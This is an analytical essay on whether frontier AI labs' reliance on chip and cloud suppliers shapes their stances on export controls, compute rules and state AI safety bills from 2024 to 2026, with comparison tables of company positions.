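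Google warned in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that the diffusion rule might impose "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It promised a fuller analysis by the May deadline for comments on the rule, but two days before the deadline the administration announced that it would drop the rule.

Anthropic wanted a stricter rule. Besides its requests about the H20 and small unlicensed orders, Anthropic (2025) proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It also asked for export limits on some model weights and more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Semafor noted that its position put Anthropic at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia.

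Anthropic also disagreed about the rule with Google, one of its cloud suppliers and part-owners. Google had criticised the rule in March 2025. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent at the end of April, asked the government to keep the rule and not to pause it while making changes. Anthropic also asked, as it had not in its March response, for the agreements with other governments to cover Chinese companies' remote use of chips. This would reduce the capacity that data centres in those countries could rent to Chinese customers.

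This is better evidence of independence from cloud suppliers than Anthropic's support for the GAIN AI Act, which Amazon and Microsoft also backed. But Anthropic again stood to gain. It argued that there were too few chips and power-grid parts to build data centres both in America and overseas, so limits abroad would keep more of both at home, where Anthropic could use them. Anthropic was evidently willing to support a rule that hurt a cloud supplier's foreign business, but it did not have to give up any compute of its own to do so.

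Meta's response, which it shared with the newsletter Platformer, mostly argued instead for models that anyone can download, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta warned that export controls on such models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so it was defending its own product.

The table compares the companies' positions that spring. "Silent" means a company published its views on AI policy at the time without mentioning the rule, and "none known" means no position of its own is on record. Microsoft's entries come from its blog post.

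| Company | Main hardware | Export limits | Chip tracking | Reporting of training runs | Know-your-customer rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs, mostly in Microsoft's cloud | Support for China; opposition to country limits elsewhere | Partial support: wanted to develop security features built into chips | Silent; wanted voluntary cooperation | Silent |
| Google | Its own TPUs; Nvidia GPUs for cloud customers | Opposition to the diffusion rule as written; support for "balanced" controls | Silent, but wanted better monitoring of supply chains | Silent, but opposed broad compulsory disclosure | Silent |
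| Microsoft | Mostly Nvidia GPUs | Opposition to country limits; support for security conditions | Silent | Silent | Silent by name; supported strict duties on data-centre operators |
| Meta | Nvidia GPUs in its own data centres | Opposition to limits on open models; none known on chips | None known | None known | None known |
| xAI | Nvidia GPUs in its own data centre | None known | None known | None known | None known |
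| Anthropic | Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, through Amazon and Google | Support; wanted stricter limits | Silent | Silent, but would require safety tests if evidence showed serious risks | Silent, but wanted limits on remote use from China |

OpenAI went further than Anthropic on chip tracking. Lehane proposed that government and industry develop "hardware-enabled mechanisms", features built into a chip that could, for example, confirm where it is. He also suggested that buyers in the middle tier use them to prevent smuggling. Nvidia would have had to build these mechanisms into its chips, and OpenAI relied on Nvidia far more than Anthropic did.

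### Why nobody mentioned reporting or know-your-customer rules

None of the companies asked in their published documents for know-your-customer rules or for reports on large training runs. This could be taken as evidence that labs fear their cloud suppliers, since a know-your-customer rule would fall mainly on cloud companies.

Politics explains the labs' positions better than their hardware does. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, two weeks before asking for ideas. Platformer pointed out that officials had already made clear which ideas they would welcome or reject. It would have been pointless for any lab, whatever its hardware,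 to ask the White House to bring back a policy it had just abolished.

Fear of Microsoft is a particularly poor explanation for OpenAI's silence. Microsoft proposed know-your-customer duties in 2023, and in February 2025 Smith praised the diffusion rule's "strict requirements" on data-centre operators to keep advanced AI services from adversaries. OpenAI could have asked for similar rules without upsetting its main supplier.

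OpenAI's requests suggest that it was more worried about rules on itself. Lehane proposed that labs work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" in return for protection from state laws. He gave the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. Among other things, the bill would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a frontier model, but OpenAI had opposed it mainly because of the duties it would have placed on developers.

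### Is Google a free lab or a supplier?

Google trains its models on its own TPUs in its own data centres, so no outside cloud company or chip designer can cut off its access to computing power. If dependence were the main reason labs stayed quiet, Google would probably speak openly about rules that its rivals avoided discussing.

Google instead argued as a cloud provider, judging the diffusion rule by its effect on companies that sell cloud capacity. In the same response, it asked the government to require its own cloud systems to work with one another and to fight "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices". Google had filed a complaint in Europe against Microsoft over such practices the year before. A lab without a cloud business would have had little reason to make these requests.

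Other parts of Google's response suit a company that develops models. Google said developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models, and that the government should create voluntary tests for major risks. In a passage about foreign rules, it wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". It also asked for export officials to have more resources and better tools for catching smugglers. Anthropic and Microsoft made similar requests, even though the three companies used very different mixes of chips.

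Google's position on China is the most revealing, because tighter limits on chip sales there would have done little harm to its business. It runs no cloud data centres in mainland China, and the limits would have hurt Nvidia, which competes with its TPUs, and the Chinese labs that compete with Gemini. Google still did not ask for tighter limits, so having its own chips was evidently not enough to make it advocate stricter export controls. However, it was not completely independent of Nvidia, because it still buys Nvidia GPUs to rent to cloud customers.

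Google is itself a supplier, so its case can't show how a lab would behave if it had no supplier to please. The best test would be a lab that designed all its chips but sold no cloud capacity, but no such lab exists. Meta comes closest, since it sold no cloud capacity in 2025, though it relied mainly on Nvidia chips.

### The GAIN AI Act and the 2026 bills

Supporting the GAIN AI Act, which prioritized American buyers, meant disagreeing with the White House as well as Nvidia. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was urging Republican senators to drop the bill. He argued that China was quickly learning to do without American chips and that American firms should sell more of them abroad, especially to allies.

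Microsoft backed the bill although most of the AI chips in its data centres came from Nvidia. This is strong evidence that heavy use of Nvidia's chips doesn't deter a customer as large as Microsoft from opposing Nvidia, which had strong commercial reasons not to punish one of its biggest buyers.

By 2026 most of the companies had more kinds of chips to choose from. The table gives their positions on the two later occasions.

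| Company | Main hardware in 2026 | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Chip bills, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs from many clouds; orders for AMD GPUs, Trainium and chips of its own | None known | Opposition through a trade association in September; its own support for limits on China's access to chips in November |
| Google | Its own TPUs; Nvidia GPUs for cloud customers | Silent | Opposition only through a trade association |
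| Microsoft | Mostly Nvidia GPUs, with some chips of its own | Support | None known |
| Meta | Nvidia GPUs; orders for AMD GPUs | Silent | None known |
| xAI | Nvidia GPUs | None known | None known |
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPUs and a growing number of Nvidia GPUs | Support | Support for all three |

Anthropic left the trade association, ITI, over the bills. An ITI spokesperson told Curi that the association's letter had "widespread support" across the technology industry, but such a letter is poor evidence of what any one member thinks. Anthropic supported all three bills while it was still a member. OpenAI was still a member in September, but by November it would have been wrong to count it as an opponent of the bills.

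### OpenAI, from one cloud to many

OpenAI is the most useful case because it relied on Microsoft's cloud alone until January 2025, then signed up many other suppliers. If that dependence had limited its positions on chip and compute rules, they should have become bolder as it added suppliers.

At first, OpenAI moved toward supporting rules on compute. In May 2023, when Microsoft was its only cloud provider, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. That month he and two other OpenAI leaders also suggested an international agency for such systems, and said that tracking computing and energy use could help the agency. Relying on one cloud company did not prevent OpenAI from asking for these rules, but Microsoft was making similar proposals, so OpenAI was not defying its supplier.

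Less than two months after Microsoft's exclusivity ended, OpenAI asked the White House for voluntary cooperation and protection from state laws. It wanted fewer rules at a time when it had more freedom to choose suppliers. The most likely reason is the new government's hostility to regulation, and OpenAI also had a much bigger business to protect than in 2023.

OpenAI then became less enthusiastic about export controls. In August 2025, five months after Lehane's response, Altman told reporters that he was worried about China but said of export controls, "my instinct is that doesn't work" (Buntz, 2025, *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China as grid strains*). He doubted that the controls were effective but didn't ask the government to lift them. Still, this was a clear change of tone from a company that had suggested expanding them.

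Altman's change of tone came about a month before OpenAI and Nvidia announced their plan for a large chip deal and investment. That timing counts somewhat against the theory that new suppliers cause labs to change their positions, but it doesn't rule the theory out, because companies usually negotiate such deals for months and Altman may already have been thinking of Nvidia. He may also have changed his mind for other reasons. Chinese labs had released several strong models that year despite the controls, and the Trump administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again.

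The strongest sign that Nvidia might be influencing OpenAI came in October 2026. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reported that congressional aides and lobbyists had told Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for controls on chips for China. Nvidia had agreed to invest in OpenAI that February.

OpenAI was openly supporting other AI regulation at the time. In September it had asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessments, incident reporting and evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also endorsed a plan to make AI companies submit their technology to outside reviewers (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). OpenAI was therefore asking for strict rules on its own models while saying less about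 a rule that would cost Nvidia sales, which is the pattern we would expect if it were censoring itself.

The silence had ended by 13 November, when *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was supporting an effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips. That was 24 days after Stan's article, far too soon for OpenAI's hardware to have changed much. Nvidia was still a major supplier. OpenAI also had the right to acquire shares in AMD, which was also lobbying against the chip provisions, so OpenAI was supporting limits that might cost it money.

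OpenAI may have changed course because the bills were gaining support or because the report of its silence had embarrassed it. Either reason would mean that political pressure could outweigh any wish to please Nvidia. OpenAI could also support limits on China's access to chips without supporting all three bills, since it may object to compulsory tracking or to limits on chipmaking machines.

If Nvidia's money made OpenAI quieter in 2026, the effect was weak enough for OpenAI to overcome within a month. Even a short delay could have mattered, because lobbying often works best early, while legislators are writing a bill. A lab that joins when the bill is close to passing takes less risk and has less influence. The evidence about OpenAI's silence comes from unnamed aides and lobbyists, some of whom may have wanted to shame the company into helping them.

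### What the comparison can support

The companies with the most Nvidia chips were not always the quietest about rules that would hurt Nvidia. OpenAI suggested wider controls in March 2025, and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act that autumn. Google, which needed Nvidia's chips least, did not ask for stricter controls on either occasion.

The companies' products and building plans explain their positions better than their hardware does. Google and Microsoft disliked limits on data centres abroad because they rented out capacity there, and OpenAI was planning to build abroad. Meta defended open models because it published them. Anthropic had no large foreign data centres to lose, and it wanted more chips at home. Many of these interests would have existed even if every company had made its own chips.

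Dependence on suppliers could still explain why some of the companies said so little. xAI relied on Nvidia for almost all its chips, and Nvidia had invested in it. xAI has no known position on any of the chip bills, although its founder, Elon Musk, had spoken out on other AI regulation, publicly supporting SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it. This is consistent with xAI avoiding annoying Nvidia. It is equally consistent with xAI having a small policy staff and wanting to sell more computing abroad, or with Musk having other business with the Trump administration.

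None of the four occasions involved a limit on a lab's own compute use, so they cannot test the view that suppliers constrain labs only on such limits. The closest case is the companies' silence about reporting large training runs, but reporting a run does not limit its size.

With so few companies, it would also be easy to find a pattern by luck. Of the six companies in the tables, only Microsoft and Anthropic are known to have backed the GAIN AI Act. There are 15 ways to pick two companies out of six, so an unrelated trait shared by just two of them would have a one in 15 chance of matching the bill's known supporters. Someone who tried ten such traits, such as owning data centres or having Nvidia as a shareholder, would have about an even chance of finding at least one exact match. A coincidental match is even more likely than this because the six companies are not independent. Microsoft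 owned part of OpenAI, Google owned part of Anthropic, and all six were lobbying the same government.

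## Will labs endorse safety laws that their cloud suppliers oppose?

Anthropic has endorsed safety bills opposed by its cloud suppliers or their trade groups. In 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53 despite objections from trade groups whose members include Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it backed a Massachusetts bill that Google opposed. But both measures regulate companies as developers of AI models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have imposed duties on cloud companies when they rented out large amounts of compute, and Anthropic asked legislators to remove those duties.

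### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and legislators later limited it to those that also cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, test for catastrophic risks, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

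The bill also applied to companies that operate very large computing clusters. These companies would have had to check the identity and business purpose of any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down in an emergency (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). They and developers selling access to covered models would also have had to publish uniform price lists.

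The identity checks would have affected very few customers. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Only a few companies could spend that much on one model in 2024, and their cloud suppliers already knew who they were. The price list could have mattered much more, because the largest customers negotiate their prices privately.

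### What the clouds and the labs said about it

Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Microsoft and Meta also sent letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Amazon is not known to have sent its own letter on the bill, but like Google, it belonged to the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which opposed it.

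CCIA, TechNet, the Software and Information Industry Association and other groups signed a joint letter written by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) in March 2024. The letter called the duties on clusters intrusive and asked who would count as the operator when one company owned the machines and another owned the software running them. It also objected that cloud companies would have to predict what their customers intended to do. The Chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) added in August that customers might leave American clouds. CCIA (2024) repeated the objection to identity checks when it asked for a veto.

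Most of the trade groups' objections, however, concerned developers. They opposed making a developer liable for other people's use of its model, and they thought the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models.

OpenAI opposed the bill too. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concerned national security, and that state rules might drive companies out of California. The letter did not mention the bill's duties on cloud providers, although Microsoft was still OpenAI's only provider. Because OpenAI opposed the whole bill, it had no need to address each section.

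In July, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes, including deleting the identity checks and the price lists. Legislators made many of the changes but kept the identity checks. On the day OpenAI announced its opposition, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom for Anthropic (2024) that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

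| Issue | Trade groups | Anthropic in July | Anthropic in August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks by clouds | Opposed | Wanted them deleted | Still disliked them, but thought the burden was probably manageable |
| Uniform price lists | Not mentioned | Wanted them deleted | Not mentioned |
| Developers' liability for catastrophes | Opposed | Wanted to build the bill around it | Counted it as a benefit |
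| State enforcement before any harm | Opposed the new regulator and the penalties | Wanted much less of it | Less worried, but still had concerns |
| The bill as a whole | Opposed, and said no amendment could fix it | Support if amended | Cautiously favourable |

### Did the clouds influence Anthropic's requests?

There is some reason to suspect that Anthropic's dependence on its cloud suppliers influenced its request to delete the identity checks. Amazon and Google supplied nearly all of its compute and had invested billions of dollars in it, and Amazon agreed to invest another $4 billion in November 2024. Anthropic also gave a weak reason for the deletion. It said the checks duplicated existing federal requirements, but the Commerce Department had only proposed a rule, and that rule covered foreign customers. One might expect a company worried about dangerous models to want cloud companies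 to know who was training them.

Anthropic also gave a tactical reason. It blamed much of the opposition to the bill on provisions that did little to prevent catastrophes, and hoped that removing them would win more support. If this was its real motive, the cloud companies influenced Anthropic through their political power in Sacramento rather than through its need for their chips, and a lab that owned all its data centres could have given the same advice.

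Some critics of the identity checks had no cloud contract to protect. In March 2024, four months before Anthropic's letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, raised concerns about the personal information that cloud companies would collect (EFF, 2024).

Anthropic's request about prices is easier to explain as self-interest. Anthropic would have had to publish uniform prices for its own models, and it might have lost any discounts it had negotiated on compute. The trade groups did not raise the price lists in their March and August letters, so Anthropic was not repeating their public complaints.

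Anthropic disagreed with the trade groups most sharply about liability. The trade groups objected to it more than to almost anything else in the bill, while Anthropic wanted a developer to share responsibility if its bad safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Google and Microsoft would have faced that liability as developers. Amodei's August letter is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was protecting its suppliers, because the bill still included the identity checks when he said it was probably worth having.

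Similar costs are therefore the best explanation for Anthropic's position on prices. Its position on identity checks could have been tactical or a favour to its suppliers. If it was a favour, it was a small one that Anthropic did not insist on. Amazon and Google probably would not have threatened a large customer over paperwork about a few companies they already knew well.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, with too little regard for how people used them.

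### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. According to California Assembly staff, a developer must report an imminent threat within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It includes plans for a public computing cluster, but it doesn't require private cloud providers to check customers' identities or publish price lists.

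Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, KQED reported. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. The Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Several of the biggest technology companies, including Amazon and Google, fund both groups. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. A month before Anthropic's endorsement, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's.

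Anthropic's endorsement shows that it is willing to contradict its suppliers' trade groups, but these groups have many members, and their positions don't show how much each member cares about a bill. A company can also more easily support a law that requires little more than it already does, and Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023.

New York's RAISE Act was a harder test than SB 53 because the version legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Anthropic took no official position on that version, and its co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version that dropped the ban but still required developers to have safety plans and report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it. Anthropic was less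 willing to support a strict law than its endorsement of SB 53 might suggest. Its own interests could explain this without any pressure from suppliers, because the ban would have applied to its models.

### The attempts to override state laws

Amazon, Google and Microsoft had much more at stake in federal law than in any one state's laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for all three companies and Meta were urging the Senate to do the same. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for protection from state laws. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in a newspaper article, calling it too blunt.

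This is stronger evidence of Anthropic's independence than SB 53. Its two main suppliers were reportedly lobbying for the ban when its chief executive, Amodei, publicly attacked it. The ban would also have spared Anthropic the cost of complying with dozens of state laws. By the time the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, many others shared Anthropic's position, but Amodei had spoken weeks earlier, when the outcome was uncertain.

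A later attempt to put an override into the defence bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. President Trump then signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House offered a compromise draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Some Democrats thought the draft would fail to rein in AI companies, and Representative Lori Trahan answered that criticism in WBUR's *Rep. Lori Trahan is working across the aisle on AI regulation* (2026).

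Congress had still not passed a binding safety law by the end of September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two bills.

### The Massachusetts bill

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would make leading labs hire independent evaluators at least every 120 days. The evaluators would look for risks of catastrophes that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. The state would publish the findings but could not use them to stop a lab from developing a model (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

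Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI and Google opposed it, PYMNTS reported, citing The Information. OpenAI preferred an Illinois law that requires a yearly outside audit, mainly to check that a lab follows its own safety rules. Donnie Fowler, who runs state policy at OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts audit to taking the engine apart every few months. He also warned that the Massachusetts reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

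Fowler's complaint about delay is reasonable, although the bill would not let the state stop a release. The bill would impose the same duty on Anthropic, which releases models at least as often as OpenAI does. Anthropic might be expected to side with Google, both because it would face a similar burden and because it might fear a supplier. Google was one of Anthropic's largest cloud suppliers and shareholders, and had promised to invest billions of dollars more if Anthropic met certain conditions.

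Still, Google had little reason to punish Anthropic over this bill, because a few outside reviews a year would cost Google almost nothing compared with the value of its shares in Anthropic. The episode is evidence that Anthropic does not censor itself over ordinary disagreements with Google, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic could defy Google on something worth tens of billions of dollars.

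The bill may never become law. The House passed its own version, without the AI rules, by 148 votes to 2. The bill dies if negotiators from the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

The companies took these positions on the five measures:

| Measure | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and their trade groups | Anthropic | OpenAI |
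| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Google, Microsoft and trade groups opposed it; Amazon has no known position of its own | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Opposed |
| Ten-year ban on state laws, 2025 | All three companies reportedly lobbied for it | Opposed | Wanted protection from state laws |
| SB 53, 2025 | Trade groups opposed it | Endorsed | Did not endorse; wanted federal or European compliance to count |
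| RAISE Act, 2025 | None of the three has a known position of its own | No position on the strict version; welcomed the final law | Welcomed the final law |
| Massachusetts bill, 2026 | Google opposed it; Amazon and Microsoft have no known position | Supported | Opposed |

### Who paid for the political campaigns

The largest known sums came from investors and AI developers. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in pledges. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future reported raising $125 million in 2025. It wants one national policy in place of state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

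Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had also opposed SB 1047, telling Wiener that it would discourage innovation and investment. The firm invests in OpenAI and in many smaller companies that build on open models. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, to Leading the Future, so the donation is only indirect evidence of the company's position.

Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs to support friendly candidates in state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised in 2025. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that a group of technology companies and universities spent far less, between $17,000 and $25,000, on advertisements against the RAISE Act that may have reached more than two million people.

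Amazon, Google and Microsoft were not among the founding donors that Leading the Future announced. They may have preferred to work through lobbyists and trade associations. Amazon and Google each report spending well over $10 million a year on federal lobbying, compared with about $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. These totals cover lobbying on every subject, so we can't tell from them how much was spent on AI safety laws.

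Anthropic's donation cost more than an endorsement would have, and it funded a campaign against policies that Anthropic's suppliers had lobbied for. But Anthropic was opposing a group funded largely by a venture capital firm and a rival's president, which was safer than opposing Amazon or Google.

### Do size, legal exposure or beliefs explain more?

Companies that don't depend on an outside cloud supplier also opposed these laws. Meta trained its models in its own data centres and fought SB 1047 as hard as anyone. Google, which is its own cloud supplier, opposed both SB 1047 and the Massachusetts bill. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 when it depended on Microsoft alone, and opposed the Massachusetts bill two years later, when it had at least six suppliers. The costs these laws would impose on developers are enough to explain all this opposition.

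Company size does not explain the split between Anthropic and OpenAI very well. Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI in 2024, which might have made it less worried about regulation, but it knew that SB 1047 would apply to it. It has since grown enormously and now supports stricter rules than it did then.

Legal exposure is a better explanation of OpenAI's position than of Anthropic's. In Illinois, OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill that would protect developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill, even though it could have benefited from the same protection (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has a lot to lose from such lawsuits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might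 be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. OpenAI may feel more immediate pressure, because Florida is trying to bar it from developing new models without independent safeguards.

Beliefs about AI's dangers better explain labs' positions on state safety laws, but they aren't a full explanation. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, and someone who thinks so has good reason to want outside tests. But OpenAI's Sam Altman also signed a public statement in 2023 comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, so belief in the danger is not enough to make a lab support state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would rather have federal rules, but they disagree about whether states should act while Congress doesn't. Anthropic's view on that question has been fairly steady since its August 2024 letter to Newsom.

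With only two labs to compare, many other differences between them could explain their positions equally well, including who controls each company and which customers it wants to attract. There is some evidence against the simple view that larger cloud contracts make a lab less willing to support safety laws. Anthropic's commitments to Amazon and Google have grown many times over since 2024, while it has become more willing to support laws on developers that Google opposes.

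Anthropic supported limits on chips abroad that would have hurt Google's cloud business. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Massachusetts bill don't provide evidence of whether it would also support a domestic law aimed at its suppliers' cloud business, because none of them revived SB 1047's requirement that cloud providers check their customers' identities. No frontier lab is known to have asked for that requirement to be restored.

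## Have suppliers used their leverage?

Anthropic has publicly opposed Nvidia and Google, and neither is known to have held back compute in response. Two other suppliers have come closer to using their leverage. Elon Musk said that SpaceX could take back the computing capacity it rents to Anthropic if Claude harmed humanity, and Amazon reportedly told the White House about a safety flaw just before the government restricted two of Anthropic's models. The government itself imposed the harshest punishment when it tried to stop Anthropic's suppliers from doing business with the company.

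### Nvidia attacked Anthropic but went on investing

Nvidia has attacked Anthropic's advocacy more openly than any other supplier has, and it could have punished Anthropic by withholding its promised investment after Dario Amodei's attack in Davos. But it seems to have paid at least part of the money, since a funding round Anthropic announced 23 days later included "a portion" of what Nvidia and Microsoft had pledged, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

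It is unclear whether Nvidia has invested the rest of the "up to" $10 billion it promised Anthropic, and that wording allows it to stop early without breaking its promise. Anthropic's next funding round, in May, included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, but Anthropic named only Amazon's share of $5 billion. In March, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be its last in either company, because both planned to go public. His statement also covered OpenAI, which had not quarrelled publicly with Nvidia, so he was probably not singling out Anthropic.

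Outsiders cannot check whether Nvidia has slowed Anthropic's chip deliveries, because Nvidia does not publish its waiting list. Anthropic gained access to about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs through SpaceX in mid-2026, but Musk's companies had bought many of them to train their own models, so the deal is weak evidence of Nvidia's attitude. Anthropic's November 2025 agreement to rent up to a gigawatt of Nvidia systems from Microsoft would provide a better test. If Microsoft delivered these systems late while its other customers got theirs on time, Nvidia might be responsible, though Microsoft might also be keeping chips for its own models.

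Nvidia has faced a similar accusation over business rather than policy. In February 2024 Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip company Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that customers feared Nvidia would deliver late if they bought from a competitor. Huang told investors that month that Nvidia tried to allocate its chips fairly. As a competitor, Ross had an interest in making the accusation. If he was right, Anthropic has more reason to fear retaliation from Nvidia for buying Google's and Amazon's chips than for its views on China.

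### SpaceX and the right to take capacity back

SpaceX is a more awkward supplier because it owns Anthropic's rival xAI. Before the two companies did business, Musk liked to call Anthropic "Misanthropic", according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. In May 2026 Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they keep Claude good for humanity, and that he was impressed. He was then willing to lease them Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI no longer used for training. Soon afterwards he added that "we reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

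Musk had openly attached a safety condition to a lab's compute. The condition would let him punish a lab for caring too little about safety, whereas people who worry about supplier dependence usually expect suppliers to punish labs for caring too much. But Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm. Musk would also gain commercially if one of xAI's rivals lost its chips.

The condition may not be legally binding. Fortune (2026) noted that it did not appear in the formal press release, and SpaceX did not file the contract with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the exit terms from both companies' filings, and the quoted passages do not mention harm.

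The table shows how the published exit terms changed. The May terms come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) and the later ones from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Published | When either side may first give 90 days' notice | Earliest exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's first public prospectus, 20 May 2026 | No initial period reported | Not stated |
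| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June 2026 | After three months, or about August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October 2026 | January and March 2027, under two agreements | Early April and late May 2027 |

If Musk's condition is not in the contract, SpaceX could not lawfully rely on it before the spring of 2027. After that, SpaceX would hardly need the condition, because it could give notice for any reason, including dislike of Anthropic's politics. Musk gave a commercial reason for wanting a short contract. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him saying that SpaceX "might need the compute back at some point".

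It is hard to tell how much SpaceX would lose by cancelling. In June it told the SEC that it could "easily" give the capacity to other customers because frontier compute was so scarce. If so, it would lose little by cancelling, which would make a threat to do so believable. But SpaceX was explaining why its business did not depend on Anthropic and why it need not file the contract, so it had a reason to play down the loss. In the third quarter, one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5.0 billion. Even in a shortage, SpaceX might need months to rent out that much capacity again.

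By October, SpaceX had also given up some of its leverage by agreeing to wait longer before it could cancel. A supplier that mainly wanted to control Anthropic's behavior would have kept the right to cancel sooner. SpaceX evidently cared more about the contract, which had grown to about two and a half times its June monthly size.

Musk has since denied that he would use the contract against Anthropic. When an X user claimed that Musk could cripple the company, Musk replied "That's not my style", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*. This is only partly reassuring, because a post on X does not bind SpaceX, and Musk has changed his mind about Anthropic before.

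### What Amazon did in June 2026

Anthropic launched its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Amodei a letter. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) called the letter the most aggressive federal intervention yet against a leading AI company. The government told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national". Anthropic switched them off for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations, AllMind reported.

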